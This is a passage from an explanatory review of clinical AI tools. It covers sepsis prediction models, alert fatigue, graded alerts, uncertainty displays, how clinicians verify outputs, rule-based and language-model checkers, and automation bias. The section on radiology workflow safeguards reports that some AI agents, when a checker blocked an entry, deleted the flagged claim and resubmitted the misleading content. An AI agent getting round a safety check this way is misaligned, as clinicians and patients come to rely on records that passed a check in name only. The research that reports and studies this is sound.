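The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial tool, built into electronic health records, that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Its maker advises against using scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this advice when they tested version 2 at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the diagnostic criteria before the model had produced a usable score.

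If the patient list shows a blank or a zero during that hour, a nurse may conclude that the risk is low. The label "No score yet: blood count needed" would give the reason and the next step. Scores missing for other reasons need their own labels, such as "still processing", "analysis failed", "patient not covered" and "withheld as doubtful".

Missing scores also make a tool look better than it is. At the alert threshold used in the University of Michigan study, the model gave advance warning in 60% of sepsis cases with a usable score, but in only about 42% of all sepsis cases, because 30.1% had no usable score.

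### Why rare errors cause alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many useless alerts start to dismiss them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. Alert fatigue is hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of a tool's errors and 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs as the tool's error rate falls.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors with a warning | Correct outputs with a warning | Warnings per error caught |
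|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 63 |

In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of errors that trigger a warning, and f the share of correct outputs that do so:

warnings per error caught = 1 + f(1 − e) / (s × e)

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. At an error rate of 10%, a radiologist who sees 50 outputs a day gets about six warnings, four of them justified. At 0.1%, the same radiologist still gets two or three warnings a day, but only about one justified warning every 25 working days. Improving the diagnostic tool therefore makes each warning less likely to be justified, unless the monitor improves too. For half the warnings to be justified, the monitor could flag no more than 0.8% of correct outputs at an error rate of 1%, and no more than 0.08% at an error rate of 0.1%.

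### The Epic sepsis model since 2021

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a team led by Andrew Wong published an external validation, in which people other than the developer test a model on their own patients. Other groups followed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), for example, covers two county emergency departments. According to Wong and colleagues, these validations found that the model separated patients with and without sepsis poorly and that its risk estimates were badly calibrated. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order comes too late to be much use.

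Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters, setting the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
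|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, across sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, across sites | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 performed better than the original at every site. Unlike the original, it still performed reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But at each site, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

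Positive predictive values were low partly because sepsis is rare. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest area under the curve, 0.92, but a positive predictive value of only 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower area under the curve, 0.85, but a positive predictive value of 26%. After exclusions, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of encounters in Cleveland and 6.4% in Oregon.

These percentages also understate the number of alerts, because they count each patient once and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 31,951 hospital stays, version 2 had a positive predictive value of 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction, or about one in seven compared with one in 25. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21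 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the predictive value low. They suggest that a nurse assess flagged patients at the bedside or that the team discuss them in a meeting. For decisions about a whole hospital stay, such as whether to add a patient to a watchlist, the number of alerts falls to between four and eight per case.

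### Graded alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried to limit interruptions by grading its alerts. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients independently after three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever the clinician moves on from an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

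A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can keep their original decision. The model returned about 7.5 responses per visit, so a pop-up for every response would have been unworkable.

Penda added the green tick after testing an early version without it. In that version, an empty screen could mean either that the check had found nothing or that it was still running, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Red alerts about incomplete patient histories had also appeared too often, so Penda changed the criteria to trigger fewer of them. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.

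From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording its responses without showing them. The study reports 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

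| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

These reductions are for the main study period, which began in March. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and chance could explain both. At that stage, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, recruited colleagues as coaches, and told clinicians how their use of alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

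The share of visits in which at least one category was red on its first check also fell, from 45% to 35%. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group, so changes to the software cannot explain the fall. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Part of the fall may reflect fuller notes, since clinicians with the tool wrote more, and both the model and the physicians who rated the visits had only the notes to work from.

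Clinicians also spent longer on visits with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with green for treatment and in 68% of those that ended with red. Raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these percentages are rough, but a clinician who takes a green result as approval of a treatment plan will often be wrong. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

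### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether fewer errors in the notes would mean healthier patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use AI Consult and followed patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

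Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also found that the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes were better with the tool than without it.

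A clinical officer heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant and credits the tool with helping her catch it (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool could help an occasional patient like this without noticeably changing the overall failure rate.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice entirely in 232 cases, so they followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716.

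False alerts cannot be the whole explanation, because 92% of the advice was sound. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians in the earlier study. The median consultation also lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians may have spent less time responding to alerts than before. Together, the two studies suggest that clinicians need training and follow-up to act on even a well-designed alert.

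### Showing uncertainty to pharmacists

AI Consult comments on a clinician's decision, whereas a diagnostic tool gives its own answer. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied whether showing how uncertain that answer is helps people to reject it when it is wrong. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, each making 100 decisions without AI and 100 with it.

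The AI display used ticks and crosses to show whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only this panel. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from the model, in which a narrow green peak meant high confidence and a flat, multicoloured spread meant low confidence. In each set of 100 decisions, 24 bottles held the wrong medicine. The AI gave the wrong advice 21% of the time because the researchers had deliberately included extra errors.

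Tsai and colleagues summarise the pharmacists' decisions, and a companion paper by Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, reports them in full. Wrong advice made pharmacists less accurate when they saw only the panel. The histogram protected them from this when the AI advised approving a bottle with the wrong medicine. The histogram also sped up decisions, while the panel alone slowed them down.

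Eye-tracking showed that pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds with the histogram, compared with 0.80 seconds with the panel alone or without AI. Across both displays, wrong advice raised the time from 0.81 to 1.30 seconds. Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looking time as a mental burden and favour the simpler panel. However, pharmacists have to look at the pills to find a wrong medicine, so the extra 0.12 seconds with the histogram may be part of what protected them.

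The experiment was small, and its statistical tests treated about 5,200 decisions by 30 people as independent, which overstates how certain the differences are. The predictions shown in the experiment were also wrong once in five times, whereas the real model is wrong about once in 65. Pharmacists who rarely see a flat histogram may stop looking at the histograms, and the trial could not test for that.

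### Timing and wording

The pharmacists saw the AI's advice together with the images. In about 42% of decisions with AI, they looked at the match panel before either photograph, so they saw the advice before they could form their own view. A triage flag has the same drawback because the radiologist sees it before the scan, but showing it later would defeat its purpose.

AI Consult gives its advice after the clinician has written something down, which lets clinicians form their own judgment first but makes the timing harder to get right. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Running the check as the clinician left each field solved this, as long as the answer came quickly. During the rollout, heavy use slowed the software until Penda rebuilt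 it to respond in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians had also been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and had to change this habit.

For a diagnostic scan, a hospital could ask the radiologist to record a first impression before seeing the AI's output and any warning together. This adds a step to every case, so it makes most sense where a wrong output would do serious harm. Showing the warning after the output is riskier, because the clinician may already have acted on the output.

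A bare number is hard to interpret, so the wording of a warning matters. The sepsis score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta, and a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what the score meant. For a doubtful bleed result, "Low confidence: possible small bleed, check the marked slices" is more useful than "62%". Any reason given has to be true, so if the monitor has detected only disagreement between models, the message should report that disagreement and recommend a second look without inventing a cause.

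### Always, or only when it matters

Hospitals have reason to show uncertainty with every output. If they show it only when confidence is low, an output without a warning looks reliable even when the monitor has failed. A constant display also reminds clinicians that every output is an estimate. Tsai and colleagues cite research in which people became better at interpreting uncertainty displays with practice. Always showing uncertainty also lets doctors decide for themselves how much certainty they need. A doctor about to send a patient home may want more certainty than one who has already ordered another scan.

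The argument for showing uncertainty only when it should change the next step is that clinicians have limited attention. Most outputs are correct, so most confidence figures call for no action, and clinicians may learn to ignore them before one matters. The pharmacist trial offers some support for a constant display, but one in five pieces of advice in its task was wrong. In a department where one output in a hundred is wrong, a constant display would rarely require action, so the risk of alert fatigue favours selective warnings.

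A hospital can combine the two by always showing a small status mark and interrupting only when the clinician should do something different. Penda's colours come close to this, but a green tick can suggest that the decision is right. The label "Check completed, no warning" would be more accurate. Before adding more warning levels, the hospital should write down what a clinician should do at each one. If two levels lead to the same action, it can merge them.

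## What a clinician needs in order to check an output

A clinician can act on a warning such as "check the marked slices" only if they can find out whether the output is right. *Verification* means checking one output against evidence that doesn't come from the tool itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines it as determining whether a proposed answer is correct, and argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes verification easier.

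Clinicians can agree with an output, understand it or trust it without verifying it. A radiologist who glances at a flag and reports a bleed has agreed with the tool, but verifying the flag requires finding the blood in the images. Understanding an output means knowing how the tool reached it, for example which part of an X-ray counted most. That knowledge rarely shows whether the output is right, because a tool can reach a wrong answer from sensible-looking evidence or a right answer from irrelevant evidence. Trust is the expectation that the tool will be right, and it can grow without any check. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven imaging studies.

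Fok and Weld use a maze to show what makes an explanation useful. If an AI's output is only that a way out exists, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the output includes the route, the person can trace it in seconds. When answers are this easy to check, even a poor tool can help. Someone who gets 80% of problems right alone, and who can always recognise a correct answer, would get 82% right with a tool that is right only 10% of the time (10% + 90% × 80%).

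The same paper surveys published experiments covering 29 tasks. In five of them, the explanations allowed verification, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. None of the five tasks was clinical, and Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, so the results support their theory but don't prove it.

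### Evidence, skill and time

To check an output properly, a clinician needs evidence independent of the tool, the skill to read that evidence and enough time to do so. The original scan is independent even though the tool analysed it, because the tool did not produce it. A heatmap or summary generated by the tool is not independent. A guideline passage selected by the tool is partly independent, because it was written independently of the tool but the tool determined which passages to show.

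Checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into group problem-solving, in which members who cannot solve a problem may still recognise the solution. Similarly, an emergency doctor who would overlook a small bleed might recognise it once the software has marked it. But the same doctor might also accept a false mark on a normal membrane that a radiologist would dismiss at once. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that correct advice helps doctors who are not specialists in reading X-rays, but this does not show that they can reject wrong advice.

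Checking an AI output can take clinicians as long as doing the work themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that places each AI-written section of a patient report beside a chart of the data it describes. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed only about 8% of the content. They rated the time saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant no difference from writing the report themselves, which usually took at least 15 minutes. The pilot was small and relied on ratings instead of measured times. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rating to physicians' responsibility for the whole report, which means they have to check all of it, however few errors it contains.

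Time also matters in US regulation. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concerns a law that exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's position is that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. The agency has not defined "time-critical", so developers are unsure which products it means.

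### Which outputs clinicians can check

The table ranks five kinds of output from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Output | Independent evidence | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A visible bleed | The scan | Bleeds too subtle for the reader |
| A measurement | A second measurement of the same image | Errors caused by the image itself, such as blur |
| A statement about the patient's record | The original entry | Errors in the entry, and facts the statement leaves out |
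| A risk score | The input values and the patient's condition | Whether the stated probability is right |
| A prediction from a pattern no human can see | None at the time | Whether the prediction is right |

Even for a visible bleed, a positive output is much easier to check than a negative one. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in the maze, where a valid route proves that a way out exists but a faulty route does not prove that there is none. To check a flag, the radiologist looks at the marked slices. To check an unflagged scan, they have to read the whole scan. If a flag takes one minute to check and an unflagged scan takes five, checking the 135 flags in the running example takes a little over two hours, while checking the 865 unflagged scans takes 72 hours. Radiologists read these scans anyway, but an emergency doctor who relies on the absence of a flag usually can't read the scan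 to check it.

A radiologist can check an AI measurement of a lung nodule by redrawing the outline and comparing the results. Two careful readers will differ slightly, so the hospital needs to decide in advance how large a difference matters. A useful limit is the smallest difference that would change the patient's follow-up.

A clinician can easily check a statement about the record if they can find the relevant entry. For "The patient takes warfarin", that is one entry in the medication list. "The patient has never had a stroke" is harder to check because the clinician has to search the whole record, which may be incomplete.

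A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, and observing one patient cannot show that a 20% risk of sepsis was correct. A nurse can still check that the blood pressure used in the score is correct and look for signs of infection. A clinician who sees the inputs may also find that the score partly reflects what staff already believe. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of intensive care deaths in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. A doctor who took a high score from that model as confirming a poor outlook would partly be counting the same judgment twice.

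### Approving an output that nobody can check

A tool might estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that looks normal to the radiologist. The radiologist has the image, the skill to read it and perhaps the time, but can see nothing in it that would confirm or refute the estimate. If the hospital asks the radiologist to approve the estimate, they also need to know what they are approving.

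Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether someone was right to rely on an AI. Judged by outcome, accepting an output was appropriate only if the output was correct. Nobody can apply this standard until the result is known, and under it one of two identical decisions can be judged right and the other wrong. Judged by strategy, relying on the AI is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person, given what is known at the time.

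The radiologist's approval is meaningful only under the second standard. The radiologist can confirm that the patient and the image fall within the tool's intended use, that the image is sound, and that the tool's measured accuracy is good enough for the next step, but not that this patient's estimate is right. Fok and Weld point out that a person who defers to a tool solely because of its past performance cannot make the combined result better than the tool's own. The approval can prevent misuse, but it won't catch an error on an eligible patient with a good image. Recording "used within intended use, result not independently verifiable" would therefore be more accurate than "reviewed and confirmed".

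The risk from a wrong estimate also depends on what the clinician does next. If a high estimate leads to an MRI scan, the scan provides evidence that a radiologist can read, but if it leads directly to preventive treatment, the patient is treated without a further check. Hospitals therefore have good reason to require a second test before any irreversible decision based on such an output.

This kind of approval depends on good documentation. The Royal College of Radiologists asks vendors for a *model card*, a sheet listing the tool's main specifications, and for training on where the tool tends to fail. It gives the example of software that cannot detect lung nodules next to the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. A radiologist who knows this can search that area more carefully. The College also recommends that staff practise overriding wrong results on cases that don't involve live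 patients.

The FDA recommends similar information for decision-support software. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. This helps a clinician decide whether to use the tool for a patient, but is little help in deciding whether a particular output is correct.

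### Marked regions, heatmaps and earlier images

A marked region and a heatmap can look alike on screen, but a heatmap only shows what influenced the model. A mark around a suspected bleed shows the radiologist where to check the scan itself for evidence.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They viewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see these ratings with a heatmap on the chest X-ray, and the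 other 231 to see the ratings alone.

The University of Michigan's summary, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, reports that clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

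The case descriptions gave the clinicians independent evidence, which they had shown they could use. Using the heatmap was a different task, because they had to work out what the colours meant and then decide whether a model that used the highlighted areas could be right. Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, so the clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test, which they could do on a ward.

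Later work shows that explanations have no consistent effect. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Much of the apparent benefit of a heatmap may come from the AI's prediction. In a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but chance could explain the second increase.

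In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, radiologists consulted heatmaps frequently, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. Yet they made the wrong diagnosis 72% of the time when they consulted a wrong suggestion, and diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. Heatmaps may also be unable to separate right outputs from wrong ones. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the factors that contribute most to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, as they did in Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray study. A hospital choosing a display should therefore test whether its clinicians reject wrong outputs when they use it, not just ask whether they find it helpful.

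An earlier scan of the same patient is usually better evidence. If the bright strip that a tool marks as blood looks the same on a scan from two years ago, it is unlikely to be fresh bleeding. Many of the false marks in the Stockholm study were on normal structures that would also have been visible on an earlier scan. For a growing nodule, the radiologist can measure it the same way on both scans instead of comparing a new figure with one from an older software version. This is only possible if the earlier images are available, and those from another hospital may not arrive before the decision has to be made.

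### Links from generated text to its source

Software that writes a summary can link each sentence to the entry or passage it is based on. This shortens the search, but the clinician still has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer from clinical notes and then checks the evidence for each one. Most of the errors it caught involved a genuine quotation attached to the wrong finding. For example, a link might lead to a real sentence about a father's rectal bleeding when the summary attributes the bleeding to the patient. Checking only that the quotation exists would miss this error. A single clinician supplied the correct answers for the evaluation, so the result is better evidence that such errors occur than of how common they are.

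Links also can't show what the text has left out. This is a particular problem with AI scribes, which write a consultation note from a recording. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes from three scribes in use, found that most of the serious ones fell in a few places. It advises clinicians to check these before signing:

- allergies, medicines and doses
- examinations that could not have taken place in that consultation
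- the patient's name and sex, if the record did not supply them
- the diagnosis that the clinician told the patient
- tests or prescriptions recorded as done when the clinician had only proposed them

The clinician's memory of the consultation is independent evidence for all of these, but it fades, so a note is easier to check straight after the visit than at the end of the day. Once the clinician has forgotten the details, only the recording can show what the scribe omitted. The paper also suggests that fluent errors are the easiest to miss, because an invented date looks like careful work. This is an inference from the errors, since the researchers did not test what clinicians notice.

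### How citations affected 46 physicians

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured what physicians do with an answer after reading its sources. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts, checks whether it has found enough evidence and searches again if not. It then answers with links to the passages it used. For this experiment, it drew on dermatology guidelines and a textbook.

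The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 responses. For each question, they answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources. They rated whether each source contained enough information to support CORA's answer, whatever they thought of that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources, so that a famous textbook would not seem more convincing. They never told participants whether CORA was right.

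The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. To see how the physicians used the advice, Chanda and colleagues looked at two situations in which following or rejecting it could change the result.

| Situation | Measure | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
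| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians were more than twice as likely to accept correct advice, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it.

Treating a supportive source as a good sign was reasonable, because answers that seemed to have one were wrong less often. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and the researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two physicians found a supportive source. The published percentages imply that CORA was right on 143 of 154 supported answers (93%) and 25 of 38 unsupported ones (66%). They also imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers seemed to have support, which made those errors harder to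 recognise.

The result on wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers did not control which answers had supportive sources, so physicians may have rated the sources more generously because CORA had already convinced them. No group saw the answers without sources, so the study can't show how much the sources contributed to the gain in accuracy. It also can't separate CORA's effect from the effect of thinking about a question twice.

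Even so, the experiment shows that reading a source is not enough to verify an answer. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when a search found little, or that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only covers the topic. Fok and Weld propose tools that present evidence for and against several options. In their example, the task is to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. A route to one exit proves little, but the shortest routes to all three would show which is nearest. Similarly, a clinician choosing between two diagnoses needs to see the best evidence for both.

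### Automatic checkers

Software can do part of the checking before an output reaches the clinician. Rules work best for facts with an exact form. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a checker for reports on damaged medical devices. It uses rules to compare dates, numbers and identifiers with the source, so it accepts a date in a different format but flags one that has changed. For free text, it measures how close each statement's meaning is to the source. It detected over 83% of errors in the structured facts and 72% of invented statements. A similar rule could compare the dose in a clinic letter with the prescription, but it could not check whether the doctor had prescribed the right drug.

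*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested rules and a language-model checker on radiology paperwork. In a simulated hospital system, six AI agents (language models that can use software and write to records) recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up recommendations. The 48 invented cases came in 91 versions, 43 of which contained a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter naming the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

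Each agent attempted every version under three levels of protection, making 1,638 attempts. The first level had only basic controls, such as access permissions. The second added 11 rules that checked, for example, whether a cited source existed and was current. The third added a language model that compared each proposed entry with all the documents available to the agent. An agent could revise a blocked entry twice. An error counted as serious if it could have immediately affected the patient's care.

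| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Blocked actions | Share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls only | 19.4% | None | – |
| With rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| With rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

The two safeguards together removed about a third of the serious errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the further reduction from adding the language model was statistically clearer. No group used the language model without the rules, so the study doesn't show which works better alone. Together, the safeguards made 404 unnecessary blocks in 546 attempts, or roughly 12 for each attempt in which they prevented a serious error. The agents dealt with these blocks themselves, but sending them to hospital staff instead could create considerable work.

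A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block. In some of these, the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

### When a checker shares the errors it is meant to find

A checker is unlikely to catch an error if the same thing misled both the checker and the tool. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors and a checker normally misses 10% of errors. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, 10 errors remain. If 50 of the errors come from a misleading letter that the checker also relies on, it misses all 50 and five of the other 50, so 55 remain.

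One reason a check can miss a mistake is that the checker shares its training with the model that made it. Sigloch and Benzmüller warn that a language model checking its own text has the same biases that produced the mistake. Using a different model may help, but separate models can still make the same errors, as happened with Stanford's bleed monitor.

The other cause is shared evidence, which seems to have mattered more in the radiology simulation. The agents had opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts that included one, whether or not they went on to make a serious error. In these attempts, 58% of the serious errors in their written statements cited that document as the source. The agents had usually seen the information and misjudged it, and the checker was reading the same documents. Rules don't share an agent's training, but they can also pass a false statement if its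 source is genuine, current and about the right patient.

Eminovic and colleagues also replaced the checker with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents. Serious errors did not fall, and a slightly smaller share of the larger model's blocks was justified. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so a moderate benefit remains possible, but the result fits their view that the remaining errors came from misleading content that looked well supported.

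A check can catch these errors if it uses evidence that contradicts the misleading source. In the collapsed lung case, the transfer letter and the radiology department's own report named opposite sides. A rule that compares the two can detect the conflict without determining which is right. The agent should then stop and ask, and a radiologist can settle the question by opening the X-ray.

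## Why clinicians miss wrong outputs even when they review them

Many hospitals rely on a clinician's review as the last protection against a wrong output. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in the medical journal The BMJ. The case for relying on review has four premises:

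- The clinician looks at the output and at the evidence for it.
- The clinician can tell when the output is wrong.
- The clinician has time to check.
- The clinician is free to overrule the tool.

Review catches an error only if all four conditions hold for that output. Suppose each condition holds for 88% of the wrong outputs that met the earlier ones. Review then catches 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 60%, of the errors. In the running example, the tool makes 55 errors in 1,000 scans (45 false alarms and 10 missed bleeds), so review catches 33 and 22 remain. For review to catch 95% of errors, each condition would have to hold almost 99% of the time.

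The danger from those 22 errors depends on their type. If the clinician catches 60% of each type, 18 false alarms and 4 missed bleeds remain. If the clinician catches 31 false alarms but only 2 missed bleeds, the overall catch rate is still 60%, but 8 missed bleeds remain instead of 4. Review can also introduce errors. A clinician who wrongly overrules 2% of the 945 correct outputs adds about 19 new errors to the 22.

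### Looking less closely at what the tool did not flag

Automation bias takes two forms. Clinicians make *errors of commission* when they follow a wrong suggestion, and *errors of omission* when they overlook something the tool did not mark.

Errors of omission can begin with where the clinician looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers. When the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram showed no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the images. A hospital's records would show that a radiologist had reviewed each image, but not that the search had been shorter than usual. If radiologists responded the same way to the 10 missed bleeds in the running example, they would find about four of them instead of seven.

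Attention can also decline over time. AHRQ describes *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially a reliable one. If a tool is rarely wrong, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss its few errors. In the running example, one unflagged scan in 87 has a bleed, so a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day will see one about every two days. In a department where only 2% of patients have a bleed, about one unflagged scan in 470 has one, and the radiologist will see one about every two working weeks. Because a quick look is enough for nearly every patient, it comes to seem sufficient after many days on which every unflagged scan was clear.

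Reader experiments are a poor way to measure this decline in vigilance because they usually last hours or days and contain many abnormal cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how a high share of cancers and AI support affect radiologists. Half of the mammograms they used showed cancer, whereas radiologists in routine Swedish screening find cancer in about five women per 1,000. AHRQ bases its warning on research into automation in general, so it is unclear how quickly or how far radiologists' vigilance declines.

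### Following a wrong suggestion

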